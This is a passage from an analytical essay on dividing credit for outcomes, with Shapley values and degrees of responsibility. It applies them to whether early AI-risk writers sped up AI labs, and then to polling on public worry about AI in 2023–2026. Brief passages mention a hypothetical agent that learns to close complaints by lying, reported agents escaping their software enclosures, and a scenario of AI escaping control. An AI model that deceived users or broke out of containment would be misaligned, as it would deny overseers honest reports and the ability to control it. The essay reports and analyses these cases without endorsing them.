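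A stranger problem is that people can earn credit for doing nothing. Suppose that a deputy would have acted if the official had refused. If the deputy counts as a contributor, the official, the deputy, the advocate and the analyst each get 25. The deputy never lifted a finger. Leaving the deputy out restores the official's 66.7, but then the calculation ignores the fact that the official was replaceable. Sempere's example of a job with two qualified applicants has the same structure as the original law. It gives 66.7 to the employer and 16.7 to each applicant, including the one who didn't get the job. In general an employer with *n* such applicants gets *n*/(*n* + 1) of the value. (The figures Sempere gives for seven applicants, 85.71 for the employer and 2.38 for each applicant, are really those for six.)

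The most serious problem in practice is that the Shapley value requires an estimate of what every possible group of contributors would have achieved, while counterfactual impact requires only an estimate of what would have happened without the person. There are 8 possible groups for three people and more than a million for twenty, and nobody has observed what nearly any of them would have done. Sampling some of the orders in which people could have joined reduces the arithmetic, as Sempere notes, but someone would still have to estimate whether a law would have passed with the official and the analyst but without the other eighteen people.

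### Credit for the past and choices about the future

*Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes Shapley's rule as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. Shapley did not devise it to reward people for past work. Even so, using it to choose what to do can lead to bad decisions.

The law discussed earlier needs the official and either the advocate or the analyst. Suppose the official has promised to act and the advocate has already made the case. The analyst can spend the year making a second case or building a test for dangerous models worth 10 units. The second case would add nothing because the law will pass anyway, so the analyst would do more good by building the test. But the analyst's Shapley share of the law would be 16.7 units, which wrongly favors making the second case. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a similar example, in which a hundred miners are trapped by rising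 water. Four people standing on a platform can lift them out, and four are available. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. As Philosophy Now explains, a fifth person who splits the credit equally will join in, because a fifth of a hundred is twenty, and the ten people elsewhere will die needlessly.

Shares can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the law needs all three people, the other two have committed, and the analyst could instead do something worth 50. The analyst's share of the law is only 33.3, but leaving would lose 100 units to gain 50. In both cases, counterfactual impact gives the right answer.

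Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that the calculation should include what the analyst could do elsewhere. This works in the case with the test worth 10, where the analyst's Shapley value becomes 25 for building the test and 21.7 for making the second case. But it works because building the test makes the total 110 instead of 100, and the analyst could have compared those totals without calculating any shares.

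Counterfactual reasoning goes wrong when several people are still deciding and each takes the others' choices as given. Alice and Bob can get stuck with the joint project this way. If Bob's $1,000 is irrevocably committed to it, Alice does best by joining, since she adds 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere. If Bob hasn't paid yet, they should talk and pick the plan with the larger total. It's not always clear which situation people are in. Funders of AI safety work deal with each other year after year, and a funder that always treats the others' plans as fixed gives them a reason to commit early to their own favourites and leave that funder to pay for the rest.

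### Degrees of responsibility

Most people would say that the advocate was partly responsible for the law, even though the analyst had also made the case. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, builds on philosophical work on causation to measure this partial responsibility. It counts the fewest other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on this one person. If that number is *k*, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). Somebody who was not a cause has a degree of 0. When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. When the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have had to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

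The official's degree of responsibility for the law is 1, because the law depended on the official as things stood. One change, the analyst staying silent, would have made the law depend on the advocate too, so the advocate's degree is 1/2. The analyst's degree is also 1/2, by the same reasoning. If the law had needed all three people, each would have a degree of 1. The degrees aren't shares, so they needn't add up to a fixed total. This method assigns the advocate some responsibility, whereas counterfactual impact assigns none, and nobody has to decide how to divide the 100 units.

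Degrees of responsibility also depend on how the law came about. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Likewise, if the official read the analyst's report, decided to act and never opened the advocate's letter, the advocate was not a cause of the law. The deputy who stood ready but did nothing also gets 0. So anyone using this method needs evidence of who influenced whom, such as Gorbachev's remark to Reagan about Sagan.

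Suzy's own score is less certain. It is 1 if we may imagine Billy's accurate throw missing, and 1/2 if we may not. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes account of how normal or typical the imagined circumstances are. This fits how people ordinarily judge causes, but it means two judges could also disagree about what is normal.

Blame, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets but nobody knows which, the marksman who fired them has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same calculation applies to credit. Suppose the advocate was sure the official would act, and thought there was an even chance that the analyst would make the case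 too. The advocate's degree of responsibility would be ½ if the analyst did and 1 if not, so the expected degree is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. For harm, the result depends on whether we use what people knew or what they should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-documented side effects gets no blame on the first standard and a good deal on the second. The same might be true of a researcher who never asked how others could misuse a discovery.

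Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and other options, so their scores alone don't determine whether someone deserves moral praise or blame. An advocate who campaigned for the safety law only to hurt a competitor has the same degree of responsibility, 1/2, as one who wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

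## Did the people who first raised the alarm lower the risk or raise it?

It is hard for any method to divide credit for what Yudkowsky and Bostrom did, because people who agree about what they did still disagree about whether it helped. Their writing drew many of today's safety researchers into the field, and it also reached some of the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. If those companies brought dangerous AI closer, the warning may have done more harm than good.

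### A vocabulary and a community

TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) describes Yudkowsky as one of the founders of AI alignment and mentions the hundreds of articles he wrote about the danger on LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. Bostrom put the subject into academic form and added to its vocabulary, naming his claim about intelligence and goals the "orthogonality thesis". His book *Superintelligence* then reached people who would never have read a forum.

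Yudkowsky built his audience with blog posts that were mostly not about AI. Davis (2025), in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, transcribes a discussion between Metz, a New York Times reporter writing a book about this community, and three people who had long been part of it. Metz recalls that Yudkowsky once complained on a mailing list that he lacked the people he needed to build a Friendly AI, and that every movement needs a book. Yudkowsky then wrote the Sequences, a long series of posts about how to reason well. Taylor, a former researcher at his institute, thinks this made sense as a strategy because people kept making the same mistakes when he argued with them about AI, so he set out to find perhaps twenty who wouldn't.

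Davis compares Yudkowsky with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and popular author who had also predicted that machines would overtake people. Kurzweil's books started no comparable movement, and Davis thinks Yudkowsky's Sequences did because they looked credible to people fluent in science and technology. If so, Yudkowsky was hard to replace, since Kurzweil was already famous for writing on the same theme and no field of safety research had formed around him. But Kurzweil was an optimist, so his readers had little reason to take up safety research, however persuasive they found his books.

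Some people in AI safety think that Yudkowsky mainly renamed and popularised other people's ideas, and that his most original thinking about AI hasn't held up well. This is partly true. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want, and the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. But originality is the wrong test of impact. Those warnings had been in print for at least 35 years when Yudkowsky founded his institute, and hardly anyone was working on the problem. A better objection to crediting him is that computers were too weak for anybody to care then, and that somebody else would have popularised the same ideas once computers improved.

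### DeepMind's first investor

Yudkowsky's clearest link to an AI company is that he introduced Hassabis and Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, when they were looking for money to start DeepMind. Legg had taken Hassabis to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people interested in advanced AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky there. The blog Millicosm's *Book Review* gives this summary of the story in *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

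At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis caught Thiel's interest by talking about chess, pitched the company at Thiel's house the next day, and raised about $2 million for half of it. According to Mallaby, there was "no plan B" because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away.

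Hassabis's recollection makes the introduction look less important. Business Insider, which puts the investment at about $2.25 million, quotes him as saying he prepared for the meeting for a year. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists Yudkowsky as the conference's host and Thiel as its funder. After a year of preparation, Hassabis would probably have managed to meet Thiel at Thiel's own event without an introduction.

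Estimates of Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind's early funding depend on whether we remove only the introduction or the Summit as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hassabis had a 70% chance of reaching Thiel without the introduction and, failing that, a 30% chance of finding another backer. The chance of DeepMind going without its early money would then be 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. If there had been no Summit either, the chance of reaching Thiel might have been only 30%, and the chance of going without the money would rise to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. To judge Yudkowsky's part, we therefore have to decide whether somebody else would have run the Summit.

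Neither founder seems to have needed Yudkowsky to become interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. TIME reported in 2023 that the subject had preoccupied Legg for more than two decades. Mallaby says that Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens. LessWrong's *Book review* of the same biography quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis did share that crowd's belief that a single careful project offered the best chance of safe AI.

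Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took up AI risk after reading Yudkowsky, also put money into DeepMind. He evidently wrote the correction under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, explaining that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and got about 1% of the company. Bostrom's book played no part in any of this, since it came out in the summer of 2014, months after Google bought DeepMind.

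### Altman's statement and the founding of OpenAI

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

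Altman meant this at least partly as praise, adding that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, writes that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, which leaves out Altman's uncertainty.

Altman was there when OpenAI began, so his word on that decision is good evidence. His knowledge of DeepMind was secondhand, though Mallaby's account supports him. The comparison with everyone else is hard to take literally, since Hinton and the engineers who designed AI chips are also candidates. Altman was also writing about one of his company's harshest critics, for whom it would be awkward to have helped start what he condemns.

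The founders' actions at the time suggest that the early writers played a smaller and less direct role. Mallaby recounts that Musk told Hassabis a colony on Mars would keep humanity safe, and Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow. Musk then said he wanted to do AI too, and he tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought it. So Musk wanted an AI company before *Superintelligence* was published. He recommended the book in August 2014, and Altman recommended it on his blog in February 2015.

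In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. Distrust of Google was also personal. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens its history of the AI race at Musk's birthday party that July, where Google's chief executive, Larry Page, was a guest. According to LessWrong's *Book review*, Page thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Musk took this very badly. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI in December. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had helped make the danger of AI a respectable reason to found a company, but rivalry with Google seems to have been a large part of the motive.

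Yudkowsky thinks the result was a disaster. By 2021 he had written on Twitter that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that everything else the people involved had done was a rounding error by comparison. In remarks collected by the quotation site Quotewise, he says OpenAI came out of a conference on the risk of AI disaster and calls it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He probably meant a meeting Max Tegmark organised in 2015. Tegmark says in the podcast episode *EP 7* that outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom were raising concerns at the time, while AI researchers ignored the subject or felt threatened.

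Yudkowsky complains that OpenAI's founders drew the wrong lesson. They promised openness because they feared that a secretive elite would control AI. His own fear was that nobody knew how to build it safely, in which case openness only lets more people build it unsafely. Someone who raises the alarm about a technology can persuade people that it will be enormously powerful without persuading them not to build it.

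### Three accounts of a world without them

Whether OpenAI and DeepMind made things worse depends on what would have happened without them. The main disagreement is about scaling, the discovery that AI models keep improving as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power.

| Without Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Scaling | Founders | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI comes years later, so the warning did harm | It took a company that believed in AGI early | Few others would have started one | Extra years would have been worth more than the founders' caution |
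| AI comes at nearly the same time, with less attention to danger | Others would have found it within about a year | Other people would have filled the gap | Fewer people would work on alignment |
| AI comes later, then advances faster and with less care | Large firms would have found it late, with cheap chips waiting | Ordinary technology companies would lead | Engineers would treat dangerous behaviour as bugs to patch |

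The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of the effective altruism movement's worry about AI was the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI and faster AI progress. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.) Alexander Berger, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, relayed the suggestion in a 2021 interview without endorsing it, but said he hadn't seen the movement grapple with it much.

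DeepMind's lack of a second investor and the slow recognition of scaling both fit Nielsen's suggestion. LessWrong's *Book review* notes that DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while. If a rich laboratory devoted to AGI could underestimate scaling, companies that weren't thinking about AGI might have done so for longer.

Most of the technical breakthroughs came from people other than the early writers, which is a reason to doubt that AI would have been long delayed without them. Hinton's university laboratory produced AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current run of progress in 2012. Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Neither group depended on Yudkowsky. Anyone interested in computers already knew about Deep Blue's victory at chess, Moore's law, Kurzweil's forecasts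 and plenty of science fiction about thinking machines. People who give this background the most weight estimate that without the early writers, AI would have been only six months to a year behind by 2025.

Mallaby also recounts an exchange between Bostrom and Hinton that suggests a warning could do little to slow a determined researcher. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

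Still, some technologies stall for decades after engineers show that they work, as solar power did. Some people think language models could also have stalled, then arrived later and advanced faster. In their account, companies such as Google and Microsoft eventually notice that scaling works, but by then chips are cheap, and progress that took years in our world takes months. Nobody has spent a decade arguing about misaligned goals, so when a customer-service agent learns to close complaints by lying, its makers add a dashboard and don't see the lying as a sign of a wider problem.

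The most detailed version of this story is fiction, and its author says none of it is evidence. In it, companies in 2026 train a model as large as GPT-4 for a few million dollars, whereas GPT-4 itself cost OpenAI over $100 million. Ordinary progress in chips wouldn't lower the cost that far. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, roughly the historical rate, the cost falls by a factor of 2^1.6, or about 3, in four years, to about $33 million. The author also imagines that the makers of chip-printing equipment license their technology widely, which lowers the cost further. Better training methods could help too, but many came from people already working on large language models, and demand for AI paid for many of the better chips. Without that work and that demand, latecomers would have less cheap computing power to exploit. A sudden leap is possible, but I think the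 story overstates it.

Evidence about culture is just as mixed. Mallaby says every early AI laboratory began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity. But DeepMind's plan for independent oversight failed despite these good intentions. When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, he negotiated for a safety board and invited Musk to join it. According to Mallaby, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans at a meeting, then used what they had heard to help start a rival. OpenAI later rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

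Safety-minded staff produced work that ordinary companies might not have paid for. RLHF came largely from safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, and collecting the human judgements it requires was expensive. Without it, chatbots would probably have been cruder, more often offensive and harder to sell, so RLHF may have both improved the models' behaviour and hastened the race.

Some people consider it lucky that idealists, rather than a hedge fund, Microsoft or Facebook, led the field. That advantage shrank as Google absorbed DeepMind and OpenAI came to rely on Microsoft's money.

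### Did they teach the field to think?

In 2026 several people in AI safety argued that the early writers' most lasting effect was on how the field reasons. They said a safety movement would have appeared eventually without these writers, but its most capable members would have repeated whatever slogans spread best, avoided quarrels with allies and been too frightened to think clearly. In their view, tying the subject to the Sequences made people check arguments and admit uncertainty.

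Others replied that effective altruists and the charity evaluator GiveWell had brought their own careful habits, and that Yudkowsky may have mainly attracted people who were already careful. Attracting them would still be an effect if they would otherwise have worked on something else. A sharper reply was that much of the field already has the bad habits, since people take jobs at AI companies, shun protests and avoid criticising their friends there. Members of most subcultures also believe they reason unusually well, so the claim deserves less weight when it comes from insiders.

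Even insiders think the habits have weakened. In the conversation that Davis published, Taylor says that standards of discussion have fallen since 2016, as people rally behind political campaigns to stop AI. Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, has a different explanation: "They got respectable and it turned out thinking wasn't respectable." Taylor also remembers a leading member of the community saying, around 2016 or 2017, that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally, which suggests that the group was not judging its founder very critically.

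Nobody in these exchanges offered a measurement. One could compare the forecasting records of researchers who came to AI safety through LessWrong with those of other AI safety researchers. A better record among the LessWrong group would support the claim about reasoning, but it would not show whether LessWrong taught them to reason well or attracted people who already did.

The early writing may also have affected the models. Developers train them on text that now includes decades of argument about AI turning on people. Some people worry that this teaches models to expect hostility. Sceptics answer that a system capable of taking over would foresee that people might switch it off, whatever it had read. That may be right about such a system, but today's models already help to build their successors, so their dispositions could matter before any system is capable of taking over.

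### How far can the sign be settled?

The three accounts differ over quantities that a simple formula can separate. Let *t* be the number of years by which the alarm brought dangerous AI forward, *a* the percentage points of risk that each of those years added, and *s* the points that the extra caution and research took off. The combined impact of the people who raised the alarm is then

*p*₁ − *p*₀ = *at* − *s*.

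Suppose *a* is 1 and *s* is 3. The alarm then lowered the risk by 2 points if it brought AI forward by one year, but raised it by 2 points if it brought AI forward by five. Those who expect a late but sudden arrival think *a* is negative, because an early start spreads progress over more years and gives people time to react. If *a* is −0.5, *s* is still 3 and the alarm brought AI forward by four years, it lowered the risk by 5 points.

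Historians can narrow down *t* using founders' emails and interviews, which could show who else was ready to invest and what the founders would have done otherwise. The origins of AlexNet and the transformer already make a delay of several decades unlikely, but a delay of a few years is still quite possible.

The other two quantities are much harder to estimate. *s* depends partly on whether alignment research done before dangerous systems existed will work on those systems, and partly on how the companies affected public understanding. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argues that OpenAI had reduced existential risk on balance, mainly by releasing products that were useful but visibly fallible, which let people discuss AI in concrete terms. Yudkowsky considers the same company a catastrophe. This is a disagreement about how societies respond to danger, which documents about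 2015 can't settle.

The formula also treats Yudkowsky and Bostrom as one contributor. Without Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman would still have been discussing superintelligence, and Christiano would probably have come across the subject, though later. It's less clear that effective altruists would have taken it up, because LessWrong was one of the three communities their movement grew from. Without Bostrom, the Summit and the Sequences would still have existed, but Altman and Musk would not have had *Superintelligence* to recommend. Each man's counterfactual impact is therefore probably smaller than the pair's, and one could have lowered the risk while the other raised it. Yudkowsky's introduction helped to fund a company before there was much of a safety field, while Bostrom's book brought in researchers and founders when the field was beginning to grow.

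## How much has public advocacy changed?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom at first wrote mainly for researchers, donors and technically minded readers. In spring 2023 the argument that AI might wipe out humanity reached front pages and the White House briefing room, and people began to credit particular speakers with changing public opinion. Such claims often conflate three results. Reach is how many people heard a message. A change in opinion means that some of them came to believe something new. A change in policy means that a government or company did something it would not otherwise have done. Reach is the easiest to count, but it comes before any change in opinion or policy.

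### How evaluators look for an effect

Foundations want to know which of the campaigns they pay for worked, and one of several ways evaluators find out is process tracing. An evaluator works backwards from a decision through memos, emails and interviews, and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the campaign had caused the decision and if it hadn't. Suppose a minister's speech quotes an open letter. If the speech had a 60% chance of quoting the letter when the letter prompted it, and a 20% chance when the minister was going to give the speech anyway, an evaluator who started at 50% should end up 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% confident that the letter prompted the speech.

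Evaluators can also compare timing, by checking whether opinion or legislation changed just after a campaign and did not change where the campaign didn't reach. This fails when several things happen at once. Randomised tests avoid that problem by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups, so any difference in the groups' later answers, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the messages. But participants read the messages only because they were asked to, and they usually answer minutes later. Randomised tests also can't measure an essay's effect on Congress as a whole, because there is no second Congress to compare it with.

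The political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt doubt that formal methods can show what a single campaign achieved. Their 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review compares two American campaigns that both spent heavily over many years and won support from business. Health care reform became law in 2010, while the bill to limit carbon emissions never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". If so, anyone who studied only the health campaign would have drawn lessons from a success that was mainly due to chance.

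They give other reasons too. Opponents adapt, so a tactic can stop working, as flooding Congress with phone calls did once everybody was doing it. One group's work often benefits another, and all advocates have an incentive to exaggerate their own part. A cause can also make little progress for decades and then succeed quickly, so a campaign's early results are a poor guide to its eventual success.

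Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge advocates over many years rather than by single acts, partly by asking whom others in the field trust. They admit that rivals may be too harsh and friends too generous. In a field as small as AI safety, most people who know enough to judge an advocate are probably that person's rivals or friends. Professional evaluators replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they have tools besides randomised trials, and can help advocates state their assumptions and check them as they work. Another article in the same journal offers a framework for rating a campaign on nine conditions, such as effective champions and good timing. Such ratings can help a funder choose between campaigns, but they don't establish what caused a law to pass.

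An effect can also matter when it is far too small to detect. If an essay raised the chance of passing a law from 30% to 31%, and the law would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, the essay would save 80,000 lives on average, yet no historian could detect the change. The lack of a visible effect is therefore weak evidence that an advocate achieved nothing.

### The warnings of spring 2023

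Four of the best-known warnings came within ten weeks, starting eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, and TIME published Yudkowsky's essay a week later. Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May, and the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May.

More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, but no leading laboratory agreed to the six-month pause in training they wanted. Musk, who signed it, announced a new AI company that July. The letter may still have made it easier for others to speak up. Teles and Schmitt describe a similar case in the Equal Rights Amendment, which failed to become part of the American constitution but led to court decisions that achieved much of what its supporters wanted.

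Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In his essay, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it with air strikes on data centres. The reporter who asked about AI at the White House the next day cited the essay. This is an unusually clear causal link from an essay to more attention, but no policy is known to have followed from the exchange. The pause letter also deserves some of the credit, because the essay was a response to it.

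Hinton had authority because he had helped invent the technology, but the field had other eminent critics. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had signed the pause letter in March. If Hinton had kept quiet, reporters would probably have called Bengio more often, but they would not have had the story of a pioneer leaving Google.

The Statement had the broadest support among experts and company heads. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with its exact wording in a YouGov poll that July. When Harvard's undergraduate association asked 273 students about the same sentence the following year, only about 40% agreed. Neither result shows that the Statement persuaded anybody, because there is no earlier poll to compare them with.

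On 3 April 2023, after the letter and the essay, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned. When YouGov repeated the question in November, after Hinton's departure and the Statement, the figure was 43%. By the end of 2024 it was 36%, in a survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The letter and the essay may have raised the April figure, but any public worry about extinction that Hinton and the Statement added did not last.

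General unease about AI followed a different pattern. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. All four warnings came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but so did ChatGPT's spread to a mass audience, and an annual poll can't separate their effects. The lack of change since then suggests that later advocacy either added little to this kind of worry or was offset by something else.

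Policy moved quickly that year, especially in Britain, but the timing doesn't fit some of the usual accounts of why. The British government announced £100 million for its AI taskforce in April, before Hinton left Google. It announced the first global summit on AI safety eight days after the Statement. Officials had probably been planning a summit for longer than that, though the announcement looks like a response to the Statement. Their papers could show when the planning began and whose warnings they were reading.

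### The 2025 scenario and book

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI systems that do AI research might escape human control. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. His remark is strong evidence of the paper's reach but no evidence that it changed policy, since the administration went on opposing most regulation of AI.

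*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out that September, and opinion did turn against AI over the following year. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. It rose most among adults under 30, by 11 points. The share of that group who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose 13 points in the same year.

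McClain and Park found a similar pattern by age. Between 2025 and 2026, the share more concerned than excited rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 52% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. It is not obvious why a book about extinction would frighten younger adults and reassure older ones. Worry about finding a first job would better explain the rise among younger adults, but it would not explain the fall among those aged 50 to 64.

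### Which messages persuade?

The most direct test of the book's argument took place at Harvard in March 2026. Co-author Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Soares and Kestin then wrote up the results.

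The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This exaggerates the change, because the answers came in wide bands and many people were near the boundary. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
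|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

There was no control group, so some people may have changed their answers because the speaker plainly hoped they would. They had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and nobody asked them again a month later. The fall among experts amounts to two people. Still, the difference between newcomers and people who knew the arguments well is what one would expect if the arguments themselves were partly responsible for the change, since people who already knew them had less to learn.

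*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a randomised test on AI experts. Each expert read one of four texts: an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay about dangerous technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. The experts responded most favourably to Russell's text, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs.

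The messages may still have had an effect that the study was too small to detect. Of the 111 experts, 87 reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that size, a simple comparison of later answers will usually detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, and very few short readings change anybody's mind that much. Using each person's earlier answers would help, but the test could still miss an ordinary effect. The result for Russell is also about which text experts found convincing, and the texts differed in subject and argument as well as author, so we can't tell from it whether his reputation made the difference.

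### What moved opinion in 2026?

By autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI, but the share varied with the question. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely. Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about concern over a possible threat. AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development, as Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and YouGov asked about technology in general.

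| Question | Source and time | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | Jain, May–June | 27% likely |
| How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | YouGov, March | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
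| Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Labow, September | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

The 27% and the 73% are compatible, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten would reasonably call it unlikely and still be very concerned. An advocate could quote one figure to show that the public agrees, or the other to show that it doesn't.

The September polls followed a burst of warnings from the industry. On 12 September, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Ruwitch and Martínez (2026), in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, trace the calls to an earlier string of security incidents involving AI agents and to a high-profile resignation. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not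 Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major cases in which agents escaped the software enclosures meant to contain them. The incidents probably prompted both the executives' warnings and some of the public's worry, which would make the warnings look more persuasive than they were.

Even incidents and warnings together seem to have had little effect on some measures. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The AP-NORC figure of 64% is almost the same as the 63% who told Pew in February that AI was moving too fast, according to the news aggregator AInauten's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*. Much of the public was uneasy before the September warnings.

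Job fears are another possible explanation. McClain and Park found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. But people seem more worried about the country's jobs than about their own. In four YouGov polls starting in July 2023, the share of workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI stayed at 34 or 35%. Job fears also can't easily explain why people would worry about extinction.

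AI products may affect public concern more directly than advocacy does. In one YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Seeing what the tools can do may make the warnings more believable. But frequent users may also follow AI news more closely, and so have heard more from advocates.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. This difference is hard to explain with products, jobs or incidents alone, because both groups live with the same chatbots and read about the same incidents. Part of it must come from politics, meaning whom people trust and what those people tell them. This is the best evidence in the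 polls that public concern depends partly on who delivers the message.

Sanders has a large liberal following, so his call to stop superintelligence may have made liberals more worried. But they had other reasons to worry, including Trump's closeness to the technology industry and his opposition to slowing AI down, which softened only later that autumn. The comparison also spans three years, so much of the change may have come before Sanders spoke. Other Democrats asked for less than he did. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and tests. His call came four days after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, and they are at least as likely as Sanders to have influenced him.

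Van Hollen was also closer to the average voter. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

Worry on this scale gives politicians only limited reason to act. Only 6% of the voters Jain surveyed put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all those surveyed thought extinction was likely but left AI off that list. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A party that can't win votes on an issue has little reason to spend effort on it. But California and New York passed AI safety laws in 2025 even though AI wasn't a leading issue for voters, so persuading a few legislators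 may matter more than widespread public worry.

### Does alarm cost credibility?

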